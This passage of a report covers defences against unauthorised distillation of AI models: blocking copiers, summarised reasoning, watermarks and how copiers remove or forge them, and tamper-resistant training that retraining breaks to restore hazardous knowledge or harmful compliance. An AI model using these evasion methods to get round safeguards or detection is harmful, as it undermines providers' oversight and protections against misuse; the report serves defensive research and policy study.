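If every attempt costs c, blocked or not, a copier pays about 1.9c per success at OpenAI's earlier success rate of 54%, and 500c at 0.2%. If blocked attempts were free, each success would cost only c at either rate, and the better defence would slow the copier down without costing any more money. These figures combine one company's success rates with another's charges, so they only illustrate the principle. Honest customers also pay the charge when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

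### How much do summaries remove?

Anthropic tested what a copier loses by training on summarised reasoning. According to Xu, the teacher was Claude Opus 4.8 and the test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model must change a project's code so it passes certain tests. A student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarised traces.

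The difference of 8.6 percentage points amounts to 43 problems out of 500, which is enough to matter to someone building a programming model. Jiang saw no such loss on another programming benchmark, but repairing a large project may depend more on steps that don't appear in the finished code, such as searching for the cause of a fault and rejecting wrong guesses.

The student trained on summaries still solved nearly 72% of the problems. Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's system card, puts the teacher's score at 88.6%. The student therefore scored about 17 points below its teacher without seeing a full trace.

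That doesn't show how much the student gained from the summaries, since it may already have been good at programming. If u is the student's score before distillation, the share of the benefit that summaries remove is

(80.4 − 71.8) / (80.4 − u)

The answer depends heavily on u:

| Assumed score before distillation | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
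| 50% | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 28% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 42% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 83% |

Summaries would preserve most of the benefit if the student started at 50%, but remove nearly all of it if the student started at 70%. The two scores Anthropic compared are consistent with either starting point, so they support the claim that a student learns more from full traces than from summaries, but not that summaries prevent distillation.

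Later training could also narrow the difference. OpenAI found that students given exact traces kept an advantage after a little reinforcement learning. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that data easily available from current APIs can improve reasoning as much as full hidden traces do. The paper concludes that a defence is likely to fail if it leaks enough for a copier to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. Summaries may well leak that much, since a useful summary has to describe the main steps. The paper suggests that defences at the level of whole batches could work better.

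### What the 90 to 99% reduction leaves open

In October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the company's more specific statement that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

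Anthropic has also described the result as a reduction of more than 90% in the rate of distillation. That claim is broader, because someone can distill Claude by training a student model on its answers and summaries without extracting any reasoning tokens.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. Suppose copiers used to take 100 units of data and the company detected 90 of them. If they now take 20 and the company detects five, the measured reduction is 94% but the true one is 80%. Once a company starts blocking copiers, they have a reason to become harder to detect, so the share it detects could fall. That share could also rise as detection improves, and the true reduction would then be larger than the measured one.

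A large cut in data may reduce a student model's ability much less. A copier who took 400 billion reasoning tokens would still have 4 billion after a 99% cut. That is about as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, though a frontier student might need more, or different, data. To find out whether the controls have slowed copying, someone would have to measure how much students improve when trained on the data that still gets through.

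Copiers can get material without using their own accounts, as Chinese companies did when they obtained recorded conversations from resellers. A new limit on requests doesn't affect text that somebody has already saved. Tying thinking blocks to an account makes the hidden reasoning in these records harder to use, but the visible answers remain just as useful for training.

If two providers offer models of similar ability and only one protects its reasoning, a copier will probably use the other. According to Xu, Anthropic acknowledges that this could undo one company's efforts, and it has called on other developers, platforms and hosting services to adopt defences too. Anthropic applies its editing check on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as through its own API, which matters because copiers have spread their traffic over several platforms.

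### Copiers are paying customers

A provider has to spend money on these defences and may also lose money when they work. Xu reports that Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would have brought in $10 million. Honest customers may also leave if a provider blocks their requests or makes them rewrite their software. Anthropic concludes that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing.

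But providers also have a commercial reason to act against copying, even if they ignore the safety risks. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the copiers wanted to train models that would compete directly with the American companies' products. A provider that sells to them may earn money now but lose customers later.

But others share that later loss. A competitor trained on Claude can also take customers from OpenAI and Google, and anyone could suffer if it releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would bear the whole cost of refusing the traffic and receive only part of the benefit. A smaller provider with less to lose from new competition has a weaker reason to refuse, and can earn money from the copiers that others turn away. Voluntary defences are therefore likely to be weakest at the providers copiers would most want to use.

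### Sharing information between companies

Companies can reduce some of these burdens by sharing what they find. If one provider bans a group of accounts and passes on their network addresses and payment patterns, a second provider can look for the same group before it has collected much data there. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing such technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and relevant authorities. It had also relied on partners to help identify who was behind some of the activity, because they had seen the same people behaving the same way on their own platforms.

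Developers can coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, whose brief on distillation lists common methods and the capabilities that copiers seek, including programming, scientific reasoning and image analysis. The Forum hopes the brief will help companies develop shared norms and better safeguards without discouraging authorised distillation.

Sharing information about suspicious accounts helps providers detect copying more than it motivates them to stop it. A provider that profits from copiers can receive a list of these accounts and leave them open. Sharing also can't help when the teacher model has open weights, because a copier can run it without an account.

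### Government proposals against extraction

IAPS, an American think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should act too. Large-scale distillation still requires substantial computing power, so IAPS also sees export controls on chips as a direct limit on it.

Companies now treat unauthorised distillation mainly as a breach of their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. The stronger claim of trade secret theft is difficult to make, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. The law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. A company could argue that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than any normal customer could learn, but a legitimate user might still receive any one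 of those answers.

LawAI thinks the case would be different if copiers obtained full non-public reasoning traces or the probabilities of individual tokens. Hiding reasoning could therefore help a company legally as well as technically. If the company encrypts its traces and blocks attempts to extract them, it has better evidence that it tried to keep them secret. OpenAI's September account describes operators who extracted protected reasoning despite such efforts. The secrecy argument wouldn't cover a copier who trained only on answers.

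Members of Congress have proposed going further. The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. It focuses on American businesses that have adopted Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb and DoorDash (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

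The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the training data. The first finding is disputed because the effects of distillation are hard to separate from Chinese companies' own work. Two groups of recommendations directly address copying, one by sharing threat information and strengthening defences, and the other by penalising illicit extraction. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or a government agency acts on them.

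A banned copier can easily open another account, a weakness that penalties would address and technical controls can't. But penalties may be hard to enforce against a company based abroad. The committees note that Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. That listing didn't prevent the copying that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu. A new penalty would probably have to affect something else the copier depends on, such as its resellers or its sales outside China. It would also require convincing proof of who did the copying, and most of that evidence is in the accusing companies' private records.

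## Can watermarks show that one model was trained on another?

When a company denies unauthorised distillation, the accuser may have only its own private records as evidence, and a watermark could add evidence from the student model itself. The teacher's owner puts a statistical pattern into the text the teacher generates, then tests whether a suspected student has picked it up. In experiments, this often works if enough of the student's training data contained the pattern. However, a positive result doesn't show who collected that data, and a determined copier can weaken the pattern.

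### The green-list watermark

Much of the research on this question uses a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the teacher picks each token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and a red list. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, and the teacher then samples as usual. The same key and previous token always produce the same split, so anyone with the key can recreate the lists later without running the model.

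If δ is 2, the watermark multiplies the odds of each green token relative to any red one by e², or about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely, the teacher now picks the green one 88% of the time. If the red token had a probability of 99%, the green one rises only from 1% to about 7%. The watermark therefore mostly affects places where several words would do, and it is weak in predictable text, such as a standard line of code. This makes distillation harder to detect in programming and mathematics, the skills copiers particularly want.

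To test a passage of T tokens, the owner counts the green ones, G, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose T is 200 and γ is 0.25. Unmarked text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the passage contains 80, z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. An unmarked passage would have a z that high by chance about once in two million passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked passages. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, they detected 98.4% of marked passages of 200 tokens.

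### Why a student inherits the pattern

A student learns to predict the teacher's text, including its biases. Suppose green words follow "the" 45% of the time in marked text instead of 25%. A student that predicts this text well will also produce green words after "the" about 45% of the time, even without access to the key.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, compared 1,000 passages ending in "the". What the student had learned from the teacher about the next word varied from passage to passage, but the watermark shifted the student's predictions in much the same way each time, so the student is repeatedly exposed to the same small bias.

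The bias is harder to learn when the split depends on several previous tokens, because each combination is rarer. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs and looked for the watermark in million-token samples of its output. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had not learned the watermark. SynthID-Text is a Google DeepMind watermark that Google uses in Gemini.

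| Previous tokens that determine the pattern | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁸⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, found a similar decline. They trained students entirely on watermarked text and tested ordinary 200-token passages of their output, a test that requires no access to the students' weights. The median p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁷ when the green list depended on one previous token and 0.1, which is weak evidence, when it depended on two.

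A green list that depends on fewer tokens tends to make text more repetitive, so providers have reason to prefer lists that depend on more tokens, which students learn poorly. A watermark that reliably identifies AI-written text may therefore be poor at showing which models were trained on that text.

### Testing a suspected student

A more sensitive test may detect an inherited mark that is too faint to see in a page of the student's writing. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call marked text "radioactive" because it leaves traces in models trained on it. They used Llama-2-chat-7B to write 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. The marks had little effect on the student's benchmark scores.

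If the tester has the student's weights, they can feed the student marked text from the teacher and record which token it predicts at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the student would have learned the bias. With only API access, the tester has to prompt the student and score what it writes, counting only tokens that follow word sequences common in the teacher's marked text. It also helps if the teacher's owner has kept the answers the teacher gave to the suspected copier. The table shows how much of the student's fine-tuning data had to be marked in each case.

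| Tester's access to the student | Owner kept the copier's answers | Owner has only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |
| API only | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

The API test scored 600,000 tokens, which took roughly 10,000 queries. A company that noticed the queries could block the tester's account, just as providers block people who try to copy their models.

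These p-values are reliable only if the tester leaves out repeated sequences and tokens the student could have copied from the marked prompt. When Sander and colleagues did not leave these out, the API test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on marked text. An accuser who made this mistake would appear to have overwhelming evidence against an innocent company.

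The tester also has to guess what kind of text the copier collected. In another experiment, testing a student model trained on watermarked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but about 0.01 in the language where the evidence was weakest.

Further training weakens the mark. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, when 10% of the original training data was marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the average p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text removed the mark altogether, but they tested short passages, while Sander and colleagues had access to the student's weights and combined evidence from many tokens. Neither group tested a student after extensive reinforcement learning, which a company building a competitive model would probably use.

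### Marks designed for students

The green-list method raises every green token by the same amount, whether or not a student is likely to learn from it. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling to make the mark easier to learn instead of making the student worse. Their method uses a proxy student that assigns probability qₜ to token t. If L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens, the change to each token's logit is proportional to

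Δₜ = qₜ(1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜL if t is red

Here is an invented example with three possible words:

| Next word | Proxy's probability | List | Green-list method | Fingerprinting (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | green | +δ | 0.18 |
| then | 0.30 | red | 0 | −0.21 |
| perhaps | 0.10 | green | +δ | 0.03 |

The new method raises "so" six times as much as "perhaps", so it favours green words that a student would find natural. To test a student, the owner measures the average probability g that it gives to green tokens across n different contexts. A conservative p-value is

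exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If γ is 0.5 and the student has shifted only to 0.51, the owner needs about 58,000 contexts to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on school-level mathematics with students trained entirely on marked answers. In the most realistic setting, the tester had only API access, and the student and the proxy came from different model families. Fingerprinting identified 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the green-list method. It wrongly flagged none of 100 unmarked students, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is high for evidence in a serious accusation.

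The mark also made the teacher much less accurate. The teacher answered 67% of the problems correctly at this setting, while the same teacher without a mark scored about 89% in the trace-rewriting experiments. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only answers to suspected copiers, but the student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. Detection weakened as the share of marked text fell.

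*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses a hidden association as its watermark instead of a bias in word choice. A language model rewrites 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces to link a secret trigger to a particular response. The owner then gives the trigger to the suspected student through an API and checks for that response.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 / 20 queries |
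|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% / 0% |

This method takes far fewer queries than a green-list test and didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy, although a much larger model did the rewriting. The false-alarm rates come from 100 repeated tests with different prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would flag other models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs.

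The association survived a filter, a small paraphrasing program and a method for removing statistical watermarks, and all three lowered the students' accuracy. A capable language model might do better, because an unexplained association in a mathematics solution seems easy to recognise as irrelevant. One did do better with the traces that Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered. The trigger also becomes much less useful once the owner reveals it as evidence, because a developer can then train the student not to respond to it.

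### Removing a mark

Pan and colleagues tested two ways a copier might remove a watermark: rewriting the teacher's answers before training, and counteracting the student's inherited bias afterwards. (Pan did this work as an intern at Zhipu, which Anthropic has since accused of unauthorised distillation.) Ordinary paraphrasing left the strongest watermarks detectable and usually made the student worse. Counteracting the bias worked better and didn't require the watermark's key or detector. Students treated this way kept at least 95% of their scores on three benchmarks, and sometimes improved.

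In one setting, this raised the p-value over 30,000 tokens from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 0.01. Pan and colleagues describe the removal as thorough, but some of the mark seems to have remained, because the p-value in their own results fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach 10⁻⁵ at a little over 100,000 tokens, which is less text than Sander and colleagues scored. The result still shows that a copier can make detection much harder with little harm to the student.

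A copier may weaken a watermark unintentionally by using several teachers. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from one teacher with a green-list mark and another with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the first mark rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and for the second from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. With two deliberately opposite green lists, neither mark was detectable. Adding more teachers made detection harder, while the student's performance stayed about the same. This matters because American agencies say Chinese companies have copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

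### What a positive result proves

A positive test is evidence against the hypothesis that the suspected model "has never been in contact with the watermark", as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) puts it. But a model can come into contact with marked text without its developer querying the teacher.

A model could inherit a teacher's watermark even if its developer never queried the teacher. People publish chatbot answers on the web, and DeepSeek has said that its base model may have learned from OpenAI's answers in its web data. Contractors may use a chatbot to write examples that a company believes people wrote. A developer could also buy conversations from a reseller or train on the outputs of another student that had inherited the mark. Some of these practices may be careless or break the teacher's terms, but they differ from running thousands of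 fraudulent accounts.

A strong watermark signal makes accidental exposure a less likely explanation, since a few marked web pages would be a tiny share of a large training set. But the tester can't convert the signal directly into an amount of copied text, because training settings also affect it. Sander and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold, with the same training data, lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. The signal also doesn't measure how much skill the student gained.

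Saved answers can help narrow down where a student model's training data came from. If the student reacts much more strongly to the exact text sent to one group of accounts than to similar watermarked text, it probably trained on that group's data. Account records may then show who controlled the accounts and so collected the answers. Even then, someone else may have bought the data and trained the student.

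Watermarks can also be forged. Gu and colleagues trained a student model with weak safeguards on watermarked answers from a teacher, Llama 2-Chat, which refused all the harmful requests in their test. The student complied with 71% of those requests, and its harmful answers carried the teacher's watermark, with a median p-value of 0.002. Someone could publish such text to make it look as though the teacher wrote it. They could also make a rival's next model look like an unauthorised copy by putting forged text where the rival is likely to collect it. Gu and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't use watermarks to blame a specific model.

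That advice seems right for a short passage with no other evidence. A test of a whole model is harder to fake, because the forger would have to get a lot of marked text into the model's training data. But the test still needs supporting evidence.

### Who should hold the key

If the watermark's detection key is public, anyone can check an accusation, but forgers can imitate the mark and copiers can confirm that they have removed it. If only the teacher model's owner has the key, everyone else must trust a company with a commercial interest in the result.

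In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm, without the key, Anthropic's claim that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text. A published test found nothing in ten initial configurations. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Claude Fable 5.1 that was absent from two models Anthropic hadn't marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated in certain conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also produced a shift of about the same size. When Anthropic later marked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

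Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many previous tokens its version uses. If it uses three or more, Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a student might not inherit a mark their test could detect.

A neutral laboratory or a court-appointed expert could hold the watermark key and run the test. The owner should deposit the key before the suspected student model is released, because an accuser who can choose a key afterwards can keep trying keys until one appears to match. At a false-positive threshold of 10⁻⁵, trying 100,000 unrelated keys would give about a 63% chance of at least one false match.

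### Attribution without a watermark

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model predicts that text unusually well. Dataset inference tests this for a whole collection of texts, which lets a tester combine many weak signals. Both methods work on text the teacher model generated without a watermark, so they could help detect past copying, when it is too late to add one.

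Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on particular data, requires the tester to have that data. Sander and colleagues obtained p-values around 10⁻³⁰ with it when the owner had kept the answers its model gave the copier and had access to the student's weights. They knew of no such method that worked through an API alone or without those answers. Xu and colleagues cite surveys in which most membership tests did little better than chance on large language models' pretraining data. Word-for-word reproduction isn't reliable proof either, since a model may fail to repeat text it was trained on and may produce text it never saw.

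A student's style may also point to its teacher. Students trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 picked up its confident tone, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite research suggesting that distilled models gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating style. But a developer can change a model's style with further training, and models may sound alike because they learned from the same web pages. Testers can use a watermark's secret random key to calculate how often an unrelated model would match by chance, but they can't do this for style. Style is therefore more useful for choosing which models to investigate than for proving that one was trained on another.

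### Enforcement after the copying

A reliable match could help a provider justify closing accounts or support a legal claim. The risk of a match could also deter companies that sell to customers or governments that care where a model came from. Even a removable watermark may deter copiers somewhat, because without the key they can't be sure they have removed all of it. Watermarks are unlikely to deter a company that expects no penalty.

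Libon and colleagues warn that vague claims about defences can falsely reassure courts and policymakers. In their framework, a copier facing a watermark has to train a capable student and also evade detection. A provider that claims its mark is reliable should therefore state how much of the student's data was marked, what the copier did to remove the mark, and how often the test flags unrelated models.

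Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that watermarks and fingerprints verify copying after it happens but don't prevent it. The teacher's owner can test a student only once it exists and people outside the company that trained it can use it, so a student kept for internal use may never be tested. If the student has open weights, people may have downloaded it before the test is finished, and identifying its teacher won't remove their copies.

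## Can a skill be locked into one set of weights?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it without collecting its answers. Researchers have tried to build models that keep a skill for one purpose and resist retraining for another. The best-known defenses for language models failed when other researchers slightly changed the retraining. Leaving the relevant text out of the training data works better, but an attacker with suitable data may still be able to restore the missing knowledge for less than $100.

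### Making a skill fail outside its own domain

An image classifier trained on one kind of picture often works on similar kinds too. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this so that a company could control how others used its model. The developer chooses a source domain, where the model should work, and an auxiliary domain, where it should fail.

The model has two parts. A feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a classifier turns the representation into a label. Training minimises

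L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · D)

L_S is the model's error on the source domain, L_A is its error on the auxiliary domain, and D measures how far apart the two domains' representations are. Because of the minus sign, training favours making errors on auxiliary pictures and representing them differently from source pictures. The constant α scales the subtracted term, and β caps it. Without the cap, training could keep lowering L by increasing the auxiliary error while neglecting the source domain.

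The distance D is a scaled and capped version of a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(s, a)], with k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²)

where s and s′ are representations of source pictures, a and a′ are representations of auxiliary pictures, and E is an average. The function k is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two domains overlap completely, the MMD is 0. If each forms a tight cluster far from the other, it approaches 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Wang and colleagues included this distance because training might otherwise change only the classifier. The features would then remain useful, and someone could retrain the classifier with a few labelled examples.

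In one experiment, an ordinary model trained on digits with varied backgrounds scored 97.0% on plain handwritten digits. A model trained with non-transferable learning scored 11.7%, close to chance, while accuracy in the source domain fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. A developer who doesn't know which domains to block can use another network to generate variations of the source pictures and use those as the auxiliary domain.

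### Simulating the attacker

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *SOPHON* that non-transferable learning doesn't withstand retraining. They tried to stop anyone from adapting a classifier for ten kinds of object to CIFAR-10, a different set of pictures. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after an attacker retrained all its layers in 20 passes through the new data.

| Starting point | Permitted task, before retraining | CIFAR-10, after retraining |
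|---|---|---|
| New network | not applicable | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 84.8% to 85.1% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% to 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 13.3% to 15.2% |

SOPHON gets its low scores by simulating attackers during training. It copies the model, retrains the copy on the blocked task for 50 steps, and measures the copy's error on separate examples after each step. It then adjusts the original weights so that similar retraining will work less well. Between these rounds, ordinary training repairs any damage to performance on the permitted task. The simulated attackers use various learning rates and batch sizes, since the developer can't know which ones a real attacker will choose.

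The developer also needs a stable way to train the model to fail. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to that answer's logit has size 1 − p. Maximising this loss never converges, because the gradient is largest when the model is most wrong. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p. When p has fallen to 0.01, this gradient is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the usual loss, so training can stop changing the weights.

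After retraining, the SOPHON model did worse than a new network, so an attacker would have done better to train one from scratch. A lock on the weights can at most remove the head start that an attacker gets from downloading them, because the attacker can still train another model. That head start is small for a classifier of small images and very large for a language model.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR, first suppresses knowledge of a hazardous subject by pushing the model's internal activations on such text towards random values. It then goes through 750 rounds of training. In each round, an inner loop retrains the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge, and an outer loop changes the original weights to make that recovery fail. The outer loop minimises

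λ₁ · L_attack(θ′) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

where θ is the set of weights the developer will release and θ′ is what they become after the simulated attack. L_attack is low if the attacked model still lacks the knowledge, and L_keep is low if the released model still handles other text normally. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

Suppose two sets of weights both score 25% on a test of hazardous knowledge, but 64 steps of retraining raise one to 60% and the other only to 30%. A method that uses only the current score can't distinguish them, but TAR's outer loop favours the second. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of those 64 steps may not be feasible, so TAR computes a change that would make the attacked model worse and applies the same change to the original.

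Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 26 kinds of retraining, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Like TAR, the earlier method RMU scrambles activations, but it doesn't simulate attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before / after attack | TAR, before / after attack | Other knowledge, without / with TAR |
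|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% / 64.9% | 28.1% / 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% / 46.0% | 28.4% / 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% / 42.2% | 23.6% / 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

By these averages, retraining restored most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR also reduced the model's other knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model trained to refuse.

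### Small changes that break the lock

An average over many attacks can be misleading, because an attacker can keep the best result and discard the rest. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the published attacks on TAR five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best run of every attack passed 60%. If a lock holds in 70% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts breaks it is

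1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a safeguard that turns a model's representations of harmful requests into noise. At two of the learning rates they tried, the most harmful of five retrained models was about as harmful as a retrained model that never had the safeguard.

They also found that standard retraining software broke both safeguards more reliably than the original researchers' own programs. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few retraining steps so large that they damaged the model. Starting with smaller steps avoided this damage, and the knowledge came back.

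One early TAR model still had the knowledge in ordinary use. It scored about 25% when asked questions in the test's standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. The next version fixed this but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Compared with the original model, its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school-level mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the side effects with a multiple-choice test, which missed much of this damage because a model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent solution.

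The version of TAR's paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 retraining steps, but the revised version claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe will resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Developers of tamper-resistant models could likewise specify which attacks they tested and for how long.

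Later research has improved tests of tamper resistance more clearly than tamper resistance itself. The *TamperTest* framework tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout retraining, because testing only at the end can miss the point where an attacker would have stopped. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that several safeguards designed to survive retraining also fail against simpler attacks that require no retraining. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treated both tamper-resistant training and realistic tests of it as unsolved.

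### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and RMU are meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two relevant terms. The stronger version of their filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it used a second model to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

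The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. But when they put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models could use it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. No combination of defences they tested held up when they both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

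The retraining is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks in about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly 8.5 GPU-hours each. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, round this up to 10 GPU-hours and estimate the cost at $50 per attack.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand extra training steps would cost an attacker little, but argue that getting good training data may be the real obstacle. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. If an attacker had to spend even a tenth of that, the data would cost 400 times as much as the computation. But someone who already has the right documents can put them in the prompt without retraining the model. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who have neither the knowledge nor a good source for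 it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the model would add little if these people could easily find the information with a search tool.

Filtering also seems to work for some things but not others. Models trained without toxic text haven't consistently resisted attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity is a general tendency that doesn't depend on precise facts, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents. General skills such as programming and reasoning may also be hard to filter out, because a model can learn them from many kinds of text. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but says researchers still haven't established which training content produces which capabilities.

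### Newer ways to keep a model ignorant

Removing whole documents from training data can discard useful text and still miss relevant sentences elsewhere. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computation.

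However, even a very ignorant model may learn quickly. Undoing the token filtering took 13 times as many retraining tokens as undoing RMU, a much smaller advantage than one might expect from the figure of 7,000.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also worked with medical knowledge. They filtered it out of the training data and tried to make it harder to learn. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made that text less probable. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one at predicting such text.

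| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

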